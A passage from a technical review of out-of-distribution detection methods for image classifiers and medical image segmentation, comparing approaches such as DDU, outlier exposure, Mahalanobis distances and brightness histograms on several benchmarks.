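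The guarantee also can't cover every image. A typical small network reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 values to 512 features, and no continuous function can do this without giving some different images the same features. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much two images differ in meaning, since shifting a photograph slightly can change its pixels more than replacing a small object in it.

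The three best-known designs are DUQ, SNGP and DDU.

**DUQ** (deterministic uncertainty quantification) replaces softmax with distances to class centres. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, compute for each class c

K_c = exp(−‖W_c z − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where W_c is a learned matrix, e_c is the class centre, n is its number of coordinates and σ sets the scale. The model predicts the class with the largest K_c. Far from every centre, all the values are close to zero, so the model can report that no class fits. To keep the network sensitive, the training loss includes the penalty

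λ(‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²,

which grows if the output responds either too strongly or too weakly to changes in the input. Penalising only strong responses gave much worse results on a two-dimensional test problem. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that their explanation is speculative, because the penalty doesn't prevent collapse in directions perpendicular to the gradient.

**SNGP** (spectral-normalised Gaussian process) applies spectral normalisation and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model whose predictions become less certain as an input's features get further from those of the training data.

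**DDU** (deep deterministic uncertainty) is the simplest of these methods. It combines spectral normalisation with residual connections, keeps the ordinary softmax layer, and fits one Gaussian to the features of each class after training. Inputs with low feature density are treated as unfamiliar, and softmax entropy is then used to find ambiguous inputs among the familiar ones. DDU resembles a Mahalanobis check on a network trained for this purpose, except that each class has its own covariance.

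The table gives AUROC from the 2021 paper *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* and from Hofman and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. The ensembles had five networks in the 2021 paper and ten in the 2026 benchmark.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers, 2021 | CIFAR-10 near / far, 2026 | ImageNet near / far, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 94.4% | 87.2% / 91.2% | 77.7% / 77.9% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.7% / 90.2% | Not reported |
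| SNGP | 94.0% | 84.7% / 88.4% | 75.2% / 76.7% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 89.9% / 93.5% | 68.1% / 79.8% |
| Ensemble | 97.7% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 78.3% / 82.0% |

DUQ and SNGP did worse than an ordinary network in every column. DUQ is also hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty.

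DDU has performed better on CIFAR-10, where it roughly matches an ensemble with a fraction of the compute. On ImageNet, it gained two points on far-OOD images but lost almost ten on near-OOD images. The ImageNet networks started from ordinary pretrained weights, as most builders' networks do, so the constraint was added late. This may have put DDU and SNGP at a disadvantage.

A deeper difficulty, according to Van Amersfoort and colleagues, is that the training data can't show whether an unusual value matters. Suppose a classifier needs only its first input variable, and the second takes a value 1,000 standard deviations from its mean. The system should flag the input if the second variable is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. Forcing the network to respond to every variable can make accurate classification harder.

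### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Outlier exposure takes a more direct route by including OOD examples in training. The network learns to classify the ID images as usual and to spread its probability evenly over the outliers. Li and colleagues write the loss as

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over ID images + α · average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers,

where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss, y is the correct label and u gives each class the same probability. With ten classes, an even prediction on an outlier costs 2.30, while giving 99% to one class and sharing the rest equally costs 6.12. The network therefore has a reason to learn features that separate the outliers from its own classes.

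Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from the TIN-597 image collection, using α = 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection of most kinds of unfamiliar image, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs in the outlier set.

The gain came with a loss of accuracy. On familiar kinds of object in new conditions, the exposed network was over 10 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. The tests used CIFAR-10's classes in other photo collections, and CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell too. Low confidence alone wouldn't cause this, because accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first, so the network had become worse at ranking the classes.

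This result comes from one small network and one outlier set, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere. But a network that learns to be unsure about a broad range of photographs may also become unsure about unusual photographs of its own classes. If a hospital used outlier exposure to catch strange scans, its model could become less reliable on scans from a new machine.

### A class for "none of these"

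The model can instead be trained with the outliers as an extra class, giving it K + 1 labels. The probability it assigns to the extra class is the OOD score. This gives the classifier a label for inputs that belong to none of the K known classes, which a standard classifier lacks.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by training a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. They then ran it on the other classes in CIFAR-100. The model identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

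The model only had to separate porcupines from keyboards, cups and skyscrapers during training, so it didn't have to learn the limits of the porcupine class. A hamster falls on the porcupine's side of the boundary it learned. A wider choice of training examples would help, but nobody can list everything that a system such as a self-driving car might encounter.

The extra class works best for known and recurring problems. If a hospital knows that its system sometimes receives the wrong type of scan, collecting and labeling those scans is probably better than relying on a distance check to detect them.

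### Scoring inputs with a separate network

The methods so far use the task model's own features or change how it trains. A builder can instead leave the task model unchanged and compute the distance in the features of a general pretrained network. Such a network is less likely to have discarded whatever makes an input unusual, as Yang and colleagues' tests of DINOv2 on images from other domains showed.

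Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, developed a score for this setting. They run medical images through a frozen general-purpose vision transformer and train an autoencoder on the features z of ID images. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, here from 384 numbers to 128 and back. Familiar features should survive this well. Unfamiliar ones should come back altered, because the autoencoder pulls them towards the patterns it knows. If ẑ is the reconstruction, the residual is r = z − ẑ and the score is

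rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where Σ is the covariance of the residuals on ID data. This is a Mahalanobis distance applied to reconstruction errors. It gives the most weight to errors in directions where reconstruction is normally accurate, and it needs no class labels.

Most of the method's success comes from the weighting. Across five tests with tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin lesions, weighting raised the average AUROC from 81.6% for the squared length of the residual to 86.0%. But Mahalanobis++ on the same general features reached 85.3%, so the extra network added only 0.7 percentage points. Di Salvo and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but it is too small to matter much in practice.

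The results also varied far more between tests than between methods. With adult chest X-rays as ID data, MaRS detected children's X-rays with an AUROC of 94.0%. After training on 1,535 images of other skin lesions, it detected lesions that arise from pigment cells with an AUROC of only 59.2%. No method in the comparison did better on that test, which suggests that the general features barely distinguish the two groups of lesions.

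Every method in the study used general features, so the study doesn't show how much a separate network improves on the task model's own features. Yang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on that point. A separate network adds computing time, and its distances can't show how the task model will respond. It may flag a change of background that doesn't affect the task model's output, or accept a small change that makes the task model perform badly.

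### Which remedy suits which error

Ensembles are the only remedy here with both a clear mechanism and evidence for reducing errors on familiar inputs. Hofman and colleagues measured each system's accuracy after it withheld its most uncertain answers, averaged over all rejection rates. An ensemble raised this average from 99.3% to 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.7% to 93.5% on ImageNet. Part of the gain comes from the ensemble's better predictions, and it still misses an error that every member makes with confidence. The other remedies mainly target unfamiliar inputs, although the confidence part of a hybrid score can flag ambiguous familiar ones.

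For errors on unfamiliar inputs, the choice depends on what the builder knows:

- If the likely inputs are known and examples are available, an added class is the most direct solution.
- If they come from a different domain, a general pretrained network is the most promising.
- If the task model's features already differ but one score misses some cases, a hybrid is the cheapest thing to try.

New classes that closely resemble the known ones remain hard for all of these methods.

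The check should avoid rejecting unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right. Outlier exposure is the riskiest choice for these inputs because it can make the model's correct answers wrong. Using a general pretrained network for the check doesn't change the model's answers, but the check may reject many of the correct ones.

Running two separate checks adds false alarms on familiar inputs that the model gets right. A hybrid score avoids these extra alarms because it needs only one threshold.

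## Evidence from medical image classification

Unsuitable images can reach a hospital classifier in ordinary ways. In eye clinics, slit-lamp photographs and even chest X-rays can get mixed in with the retinal images meant for the classifier, according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Images from new scanners, or of diseases missing from the training data, are harder to notice.

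In *A benchmark of medical out of distribution detection* (2020), Cao, Huang and colleagues sorted out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs into three groups: badly prepared images, images with unseen conditions or artefacts, and unrelated images such as photographs of cats. They tested 16 methods on chest X-rays, retinal images and tissue slides. Gutbrod and colleagues object that most of these tests used a single OOD dataset and that natural images have little relevance in medicine.

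Their own benchmark, OpenMIBOOD, is much broader. It applies 24 post-hoc methods to three classifiers, using 14 datasets in all.

| Task | Familiar images | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find dividing cells on tissue slides | One cancer type, one scanner | Other scanners | Other cancer types, from people and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with different stains |
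| Name the instrument in surgical video | Gall-bladder operations without smoke | Smoke | Unknown instruments in gall-bladder, bowel and pig-kidney operations | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| Tell healthy brains from Alzheimer's | One type of MRI scan | Another type of MRI scan, another scanner | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

These are the AUROCs on near-OOD images, which Gutbrod and colleagues consider the riskiest for patients. ViM is the hybrid of logits and feature residuals described earlier.

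| Score | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain scans | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis, single-layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% |
| Softmax confidence | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |

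Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The single-layer distance works well on brain scans but is not much better than guessing on tissue slides. Confidence performs about as well as guessing on all three tasks.

Gutbrod and colleagues also report what share of familiar images each check would reject if its threshold were set to catch 95% of near-OOD images. The average was 12% for the multi-layer distance, 51% for the single-layer distance and 92% for confidence. Their text defines the figure as the usual FPR@95, which is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. But every value on the surgical task is a multiple of 1/427, and the test set has 427 familiar frames, which indicates that the figure is a share of familiar images.

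### Features or logits

Methods that use features generally did better than those that use logits, the reverse of what Gutbrod and colleagues found on ImageNet. They suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, so their features may form tighter clusters. Whatever the reason, a ranking based on everyday photographs is a poor guide to which method a hospital should use.

The advantage of features also depends on the network. On one of Yue and colleagues' endoscopy datasets, Mahalanobis distance had a lower AUROC than confidence with a ResNet-18 (84.1% against 90.3%), but a higher one with DeiT, a vision transformer (94.5% against 87.1%). On a second dataset with more classes, neither score was above 76% with either network.

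### Why the best result misleads

The multi-layer distance had an advantage over the other methods because its layer weights were tuned on OOD examples, as in Lee and colleagues' original method. These examples came from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. The other methods could use the validation images only to choose a few settings, and the single-layer distance has none.

The tissue slides also show what the method detects. In some near-OOD groups, only the cancer type differs from the training data, because the same institution prepared and scanned the slides in the same way. In the others, the scanner or stain differs too. The table averages the AUROCs that Gutbrod and colleagues report for each group.

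| What differs from the training data | Multi-layer | Single-layer | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner only | 99.2% | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| Cancer type, with scanner or stain | 99.5% | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| Cancer type only | 72.6% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The multi-layer distance detects a new scanner almost perfectly, whether or not the cancer type has also changed, but it misses far more images when only the cancer type changes. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which respond to basic features such as edges and colours. Anthony and Kamnitsas's pacemaker study also found useful signals in earlier layers.

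Detecting a new scanner is useful because the model may be less accurate on its images. But the 96.1% average mostly reflects differences in how the images were made, so it is weak evidence that the method would detect an unknown disease in images from the hospital's usual equipment.

The same doubt applies to the single-layer distance on brain scans, because it may have detected where the scans came from rather than the lesions. It had an AUROC of about 94% to 95% for strokes and for tumours, but those scans came from other collections. It also averaged 96.3% on the two covariate shifts, in which the patients had no new disease.

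### Using several layers without OOD data

In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) confirmed that the fitted weights depend heavily on the OOD images used to fit them. The fit gave more weight to early layers on tissue slides, middle layers on surgical video and late layers on ImageNet. In their tests, the multi-layer distance averaged 98.4% on the medical tasks and only 54.4% on ImageNet.

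Their alternative, PRISM, needs only ID data:

1. Take features from several depths of the network and rescale each layer's vector to length 1.
2. Join these vectors into one long vector.
3. Find the 512 principal directions of the training vectors.
4. Compute a Mahalanobis distance within those directions, and multiply it by the squared length of whatever lies outside them.

PRISM averaged 94.9% on the medical tasks, against 83.5% for the single-layer distance. These averages are not comparable with those of Gutbrod and colleagues, because PRISM's tests also included far-OOD images and an added group of "extreme" images, such as everyday photographs shown to the surgical classifier. Still, PRISM's higher average suggests that much of the benefit of early layers is available without OOD examples. It doesn't establish whether PRISM is any better at detecting a new cancer type on a familiar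 scanner.

On the medical tasks, the part of the vector outside the principal directions did slightly better alone (95.7%) than the full score. On ImageNet it did much worse alone (76.4%) than the full score (89.9%). The full score is therefore a compromise for builders who don't know which kind of difference to expect.

Dividing features by their length usually helped on ImageNet, but the same tests show that it can hurt detection. It lowered the AUROC of the single-layer Mahalanobis distance from 76.5% to 56.5% on near-OOD surgical frames, though it raised it from 51.5% to 66.6% on the far-OOD surgical images.

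### The overconfident grasper

The benchmark's clearest confident errors occurred when the surgical classifier labeled frames from robotic kidney operations as "grasper." Its confidence in that label averaged 94% on these frames, compared with 79% on familiar ones.

To see why, Gutbrod and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the features using t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Most of the robotic frames lay near the graspers. The researchers suspect that the classifier tends to predict "grasper" for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class.

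One might expect a distance check to fail on features like these, but the results depend on the distance:

| Score | AUROC on the robotic frames |
| --- | --- |
| Energy (from the logits) | 14.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 34.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 72.5% |
| Mahalanobis, single-layer | 94.8% |
| Feature residual | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 99.9% |

The feature residual's high score suggests that the robotic frames differ from the graspers mainly in directions where the training features hardly vary. These differences are small in absolute terms, so they barely affect a t-SNE map or the ordinary distance to the nearest neighbours, but the Mahalanobis distance magnifies them.

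The point (0.5, 1) in the worked example was a similar case, where the relative distance cancelled out the feature that exposed the point. The same effect may explain why the relative distance did so much worse than the plain distance on the robotic frames.

A single-layer threshold that catches 95% of the robotic frames would still reject 19% of familiar frames, while a confidence threshold that catches as many would reject every familiar frame.

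The stroke scans caused a similar problem. When the Alzheimer's classifier predicted "healthy", its outputs were almost the same for the stroke scans as for familiar ones, so confidence could not separate the two groups.

### Smoke in the operating field

Surgeons often seal tissue with heat, which makes smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues sorted smoky frames into two groups by whether the instrument was still clearly recognisable.

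| Score | Medium smoke, instrument clear | Heavy smoke, instrument unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 45.7% | 84.4% |
| ViM | 63.6% | 81.1% |
| Mahalanobis, single-layer | 38.3% | 73.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 24.0% | 44.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 23.8% | 40.3% |

Gutbrod and colleagues explain that medium smoke often drifts over parts of the image away from the instrument. The classifier bases its answer mainly on the instrument, so its features contain little information about the smoke. They add that a classifier trained to recognise organs would probably respond more strongly to smoke, because it can hide an organ's surface.

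This could explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one of 24%, which means that the check usually rates the smoky frame as more familiar than the clear one. The cause may be how they divided the videos. All the clear test frames come from a single operation that was not in the training data. The smoky test frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied training frames. A smoky frame may therefore show the same patient and lighting as the training data, while the clear frames show a new patient. If so, the low scores partly reflect differences between operations.

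Accepting medium smoke may also be the right decision, since the classifier may well name a clearly visible instrument correctly.

### When far-OOD images look familiar

The surgical classifier's far-OOD images come from other fields of medicine, yet the single-layer distance detected them less well than the near-OOD ones.

| Score | Bowel polyps | Cataract surgery | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
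| Mahalanobis, single-layer | 40.2% | 62.8% | 51.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 31.2% | 44.3% | 37.8% |
| Softmax confidence | 28.5% | 36.6% | 32.5% |

The polyp images are less strange to this classifier than the term "out-of-distribution" suggests. It has a "no instrument" class, trained on frames of bare tissue inside the abdomen, and this label is correct for 99% of the polyp images, since only 10 of the 1,000 contain an instrument. Gutbrod and colleagues count it as a failure of confidence that the classifier gave the label more confidently to polyps than to familiar frames. But a check for wrong answers should accept the polyp images, even though a check for intended use should reject them.

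That explanation does not apply to the cataract images, because their instruments are entirely different from those in the training data. However, every surgical result comes from comparing OOD images with the same 427 frames from one operation. If that operation looks unusual, all the AUROCs are too low. Adding a second test operation could change the figures noticeably.

### Easier cases

Far-OOD detection works better when the anatomy looks clearly different. On the brain-scan task, the single-layer distance and nearest neighbours each separated heart and abdomen scans perfectly from brain scans. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports perfect scores for detecting scans of the wrong organ and some artefacts, using a normalizing flow added to a finished model. The paper calls for more work on under-represented populations and clinical conditions.

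*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a single case in which a chest X-ray classifier received an X-ray of a foot. The classifier predicted "No finding", which a doctor could mistake for a clean result. The distance check rejected the image because its Mahalanobis distance was 71.65, above the threshold of 55.56. The classifier's confidence was 0.54, below the threshold of 0.77, so this wasn't a confident error, and checking confidence alone would have been enough to reject the image.

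### Other diseases in the same organ

A slide that shows the right organ but the wrong disease is a harder problem for a pathologist. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* with a classifier that distinguishes the two most common types of lung cancer. They used more than 14,700 slides from five collections. A foundation model, a large network pretrained for general use, turned each slide into a vector, and a small network learned to classify the vectors.

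On five sets of slides showing cancers of the pancreas, brain, colon and breast, the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 91% to 95%, compared with 77% to 81% for confidence. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar slides would also have accepted 31% to 51% of the slides in these five sets. When Kahya and colleagues used a different foundation model that represents small patches of each slide, the Mahalanobis AUROCs on the same sets fell to between 62% and 84%.

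Within the lung, the distance did worse than on other organs. The table compares it with ZIO, the method that Kahya and colleagues propose.

| Unfamiliar lung slides | Mahalanobis distance | ZIO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-cancerous findings, such as calcification | 72.3% | 97.6% |
| Benign conditions that resemble cancer | 74.4% | 97.3% |
| Rare lung cancers | 79.7% | 87.0% |

ZIO uses a foundation model trained to match slides with written descriptions. For each known cancer type, it averages the vector of one example slide with the vector of a text description, and rescales the result to length 1. It scores a new slide's familiarity as the highest cosine similarity between the slide's vector and any of these averages. The text probably helps because it identifies the disease without the incidental details of one patient's slide.

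Kahya and colleagues attribute ZIO's lead to the method itself, since every method started from the same foundation-model vectors. But ZIO used those vectors directly, while the Mahalanobis distance used features from the small network trained on top of them. Some of ZIO's lead may therefore come from avoiding feature collapse, and a Mahalanobis distance on the original vectors would be a fairer comparison.

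Rare cancers were the hardest group for ZIO and the one where a confident wrong label could most easily lead to the wrong treatment.

### Asking a doctor about some of the cases

A hospital could also use doctors' reviews to improve the check while it runs. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *CHILD* with two collections of skin images and two of tissue images. Their method sends up to 5% of cases for review, choosing those that score just on the familiar side of an estimated boundary. It focuses on these because wrongly accepting an unfamiliar image is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting a familiar one.

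The system stores the features of each reviewed image with the doctor's verdict. It then compares each new image with the stored ones and adjusts the score by

β(similarity to the closest familiar case − similarity to the closest unfamiliar case),

where β is a small constant. If the new image is very similar to a stored case, the system makes a larger adjustment in the same direction. The network itself doesn't change.

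Reviewing 5% of cases lowered the average FPR@95 from 72.6% to 60.3%. The rate fell from 51.3% to 22.4% on slides of colon tissue, but by only one or two percentage points on breast tissue and one of the skin collections. Choosing the cases carefully made little difference, since reviewing a random 5% gave an average of 62.5%.

Ye and colleagues used the datasets' labels as the verdicts instead of asking doctors, so every review was correct and immediate. In a clinic, some verdicts would be wrong, which would push the scores of similar images in the wrong direction, and others would arrive only after a biopsy.

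### Use in hospitals

No published study appears to have reported what happened to patients or staff workload when a distance or density check was used with a medical image classifier in live clinical practice. The results above come from stored images, mostly in public research collections. The work closest to clinical use is *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which retrospectively tested checks for a deployed liver-outlining model on routine scans.

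Benchmark collections differ from clinical work in ways that affect the results. In OpenMIBOOD, the average shifted or OOD dataset is 3 to 59 times as large as the familiar test set, whereas most images in a hospital are familiar. The familiar test sets are also small, with 251 tissue crops, 427 surgical frames and 181 brain scans. A threshold that rejects 5% of the brain scans depends on nine of them.

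A review of Alzheimer's models, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, recommends starting with a silent trial, in which the system processes real patients' scans but doctors don't see its output. For an OOD check, this trial could measure how many scans the check flags each day and how many of those flags are justified. A live trial would then compare doctors working with and without the system, recording changes in their decisions, review time, extra investigations and serious errors. According to the review, researchers have not yet completed comparable trials for Alzheimer's disease.

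## Evidence from medical image segmentation

A segmentation model outlines an organ or lesion by predicting whether each voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) belongs to it. Doctors use these outlines, for example, to plan radiotherapy or to measure how far a disease has spread.

The usual measure of quality is the Dice score. If A is the set of voxels in the model's outline and B the set in an expert's, then

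Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| is the number of voxels in A and A ∩ B contains the voxels in both. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. If each outline contains 1,000 voxels and they share 800, the score is 0.8. The same slip costs a small structure more than a large one. Shifting a cube by one voxel gives a Dice score of 0.975 if the cube is 40 voxels wide, but 0.75 if it is 4 voxels wide.

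Segmentation quality is therefore a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a threshold for failure. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) set it at 0.6 in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*.

An inaccurate outline can look plausible. In one example, the model marked several healthy regions of a lung as diseased. Covid-19 lesions often appear as scattered patches, so the extra regions didn't look out of place, and even a trained radiologist might not have noticed the error straight away.

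### A distance for lung scans

González and colleagues used nnU-Net, a popular framework that configures a segmentation network to suit its training data. They trained the network on 160 CT scans of Covid-19 patients from several countries and held out 39 more as in-distribution test scans.

The network processes a scan in overlapping patches. For each patch, González and colleagues took the features at the end of the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the image before the other half draws the outline. They averaged neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 remained, then computed the Mahalanobis distance from these features to one Gaussian fitted to all the training patches. They spread each patch's distance over its voxels, with more weight at the centre, and averaged over the whole scan to get one score per patient.

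The table compares the distance with softmax confidence. "Accepted" is the share of unfamiliar scans that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of the training scans.

| Unfamiliar scans | Distance, AUROC | Distance, accepted | Confidence, AUROC | Confidence, accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung scans from two other collections | 96% | 4% | 61% | 84% |
| Familiar scans with artificial artefacts | 83% | 45% | 55% | 94% |
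| Familiar scans, rescaled, rotated or shifted | 89% | 24% | 56% | 89% |
| Covid-19 patients at another hospital | 93% | 14% | 86% | 42% |
| Other lung diseases, same hospital | 92% | 18% | 87% | 62% |
| Spleen scans | 96% | 7% | 89% | 85% |
| Colon scans | 98% | 0% | 89% | 81% |

They repeated the test with MRI models that outline the hippocampus (a small structure in the brain) and the prostate. In both cases, the distance perfectly separated in-distribution scans from those that came from other sources.

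These were strong results in 2022, and they made the Mahalanobis distance a standard method for segmentation. But the comparison left out ensembles because González and colleagues wanted a check for models that were already trained.

The threshold also rejected more than the intended 5% of familiar scans. The reported error rates imply that it rejected 5 of the 39 familiar test scans, or 13%. Some excess is expected when a threshold is set on training data. The problem was far worse with a second type of network. The distance computed from one of its layers had an AUROC of 94%, but the threshold rejected about 95% of the familiar test scans.

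The more basic limitation is that the distance didn't track the quality of the outlines very well. The model's outlines were much worse for patients with other lung diseases than for Covid-19 patients at the same hospital, yet the two groups had similar distances. The check also flagged many unfamiliar scans that the model outlined well, and it missed familiar scans with bad outlines, such as those with very small lesions.

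Even so, filtering scans by distance can raise the average quality of the outlines that reach a doctor. Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of the method in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*. The scans it accepted had an average Dice score of 0.74, compared with 0.58 to 0.61 for those accepted using the other detection scores.

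### Reducing the features

A segmentation network must preserve spatial information, so even its most compressed layer is much larger than a classifier's feature vector. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detception*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) applied the Mahalanobis formula to the unreduced features of a network that outlines the liver on MRI scans. Inverting the covariance matrix took about 2.6 hours, and storing the result took 75.5 GB.

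The resulting distances also failed to separate the scans the model had outlined well from those it had outlined badly. Test scans in both groups had an average distance of about 1.5 billion, compared with about 1,200 for the training scans. The 337 training scans were far too few to estimate the covariance of so many features.

Woodland and colleagues define an OOD scan as one that the model outlines badly, so their AUROCs measure failure detection. They count an outline as bad if its Dice score is below 0.95, because outlines that reach this score rarely need editing. For one model that almost never reached 0.95, they used 0.80 instead. The table gives AUROC for four liver models. "Reduced" means that they kept only some principal directions, and "averaged" means that they averaged neighbouring features.

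| Model and test scans | Mahalanobis, unreduced | Mahalanobis, reduced | Nearest neighbours, unreduced | Nearest neighbours, averaged | Softmax confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRI transformer, 27 scans | 48% | 93% | 87% | 94% | 96% |
| MRI transformer, 352 scans | 53% | 85% | 76% | 87% | 57% |
| MRI nnU-Net, 352 scans | 69% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 45% |
| CT nnU-Net, 248 scans | 41% | 56% | 52% | 54% | 72% |

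Reducing the dimensionality of the features made the Mahalanobis distance effective on all three MRI models. Nearest neighbours did better than the Mahalanobis distance on unreduced features every time. The nearest-neighbour method also took seconds instead of hours because it does not require inverting a covariance matrix.

In these tests, the nearest-neighbour score often depended on scans that were not very close. For the unreduced MRI features, the best k was 256, the largest value tried, out of 337 or 371 training scans, so the score measured the distance to most of the training set. Euclidean distance to the average scan might have worked about as well.

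These figures are also optimistic because Woodland and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best AUROC on the test scans. The results for the MRI nnU-Net are particularly uncertain, since only 3 of its 352 outlines counted as good.

When failures are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still create a lot of unnecessary review. The second MRI transformer produced only 7 bad outlines in 352 scans. To catch 90% of them with the reduced Mahalanobis distance, a hospital would also have to flag 34% of the good outlines, or about 117 scans.

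None of the distances worked well on CT. A different method of reducing the features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 68%, still below the AUROC for confidence. The CT model was very accurate, with an average Dice score of 0.97, so many of the segmentations counted as failures were probably only slightly worse than the successes.

On the 27 MRI scans, Woodland and colleagues also tested methods that compare several predictions, and these beat both distances. An ensemble of five networks had an AUROC of 96%. Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of one network switched off, separated good outlines from bad ones perfectly.

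### Comparing brightness alone

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, asked how much of this detection requires a neural network. Their method reduces each scan to a histogram of how many voxels fall into each brightness range, without recording where those voxels are. It then measures the distance from a new scan's histogram to the nearest training histogram, or the Mahalanobis distance to the training histograms as a whole.

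They compared this with six deep-learning methods on 13 tests. The familiar scans were chest CTs for a model that outlines lung nodules and brain MRIs for a model that outlines a benign tumour of the hearing nerve. The table shows the average FPR@95. Random guessing would score 95%.

| Method | CT | MRI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness histogram, nearest neighbour | 43% | 8% |
| Brightness histogram, Mahalanobis | 58% | 7% |
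| Summary of network features, nearest neighbour | 42% | 21% |
| Network trained to find artificial anomalies | 36% | 41% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 68% | 81% |
| Uncertainty of a single network's output | 78% | 83% |

The histogram performed about as well as the best deep detectors on CT and much better on MRI. It detected every MRI scan from a different scanner but missed 88% of the CT scans from different scanners. This is probably because CT brightness follows a fixed physical scale, whereas MRI has no agreed calibration, so a new MRI scanner often changes the brightness of the whole image.

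A perfect score from a histogram also shows how easy some of these tests are. If counting bright and dark voxels can separate two collections of scans, a deep detector that separates them isn't necessarily responding to the disease or the outline.

*Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) measures how much segmentation quality is still lost on unfamiliar scans after each check has rejected some of them. The loss for each unfamiliar scan is how far its Dice score falls below the average for familiar scans, or zero if the check rejects it. The paper averages this loss over all unfamiliar scans, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar scans.

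On CT, the histogram check cut the average loss from 0.38 to 0.16. On MRI, the loss was only 0.05 without a check, and the histogram cut it to zero by rejecting nearly all unfamiliar scans, including many that the model could handle.

The uncertainty of a single network's output had the worst average AUROC on MRI, at 47%, but the best result on this measure, a loss of −0.01. The loss is negative because the model outlined some of the unfamiliar scans this method accepted better than the average familiar scan. For example, the model often correctly outlined nothing in a healthy brain, whereas a classifier faced with a new class has no correct answer available.

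### Looking around the predicted tumour

If a whole scan contains too much irrelevant variation, an out-of-distribution check can focus on the region the model has outlined. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) tried this in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, using a model that outlines lung tumours on CT. For each scan, they cut out four cubes that contained a predicted tumour and averaged the network's features over each cube.

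They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate lung-cancer scans from examples of unfamiliar ones. As few as 20 scans of each kind were enough for good results. For comparison, they fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the same features using only the lung-cancer scans. These are the AUROCs:

| Unfamiliar scans | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence | Random forest |
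| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood clots in the lung | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| Suspected Covid-19, negative test | 84.5% | 86.6% | 93.3% |
| Kidney cancer | 99.2% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Healthy pancreas | 99.2% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Covid-19, not used in training | 71.2% | 89.4% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, not used in training | 96.4% | 91.9% | 97.3% |

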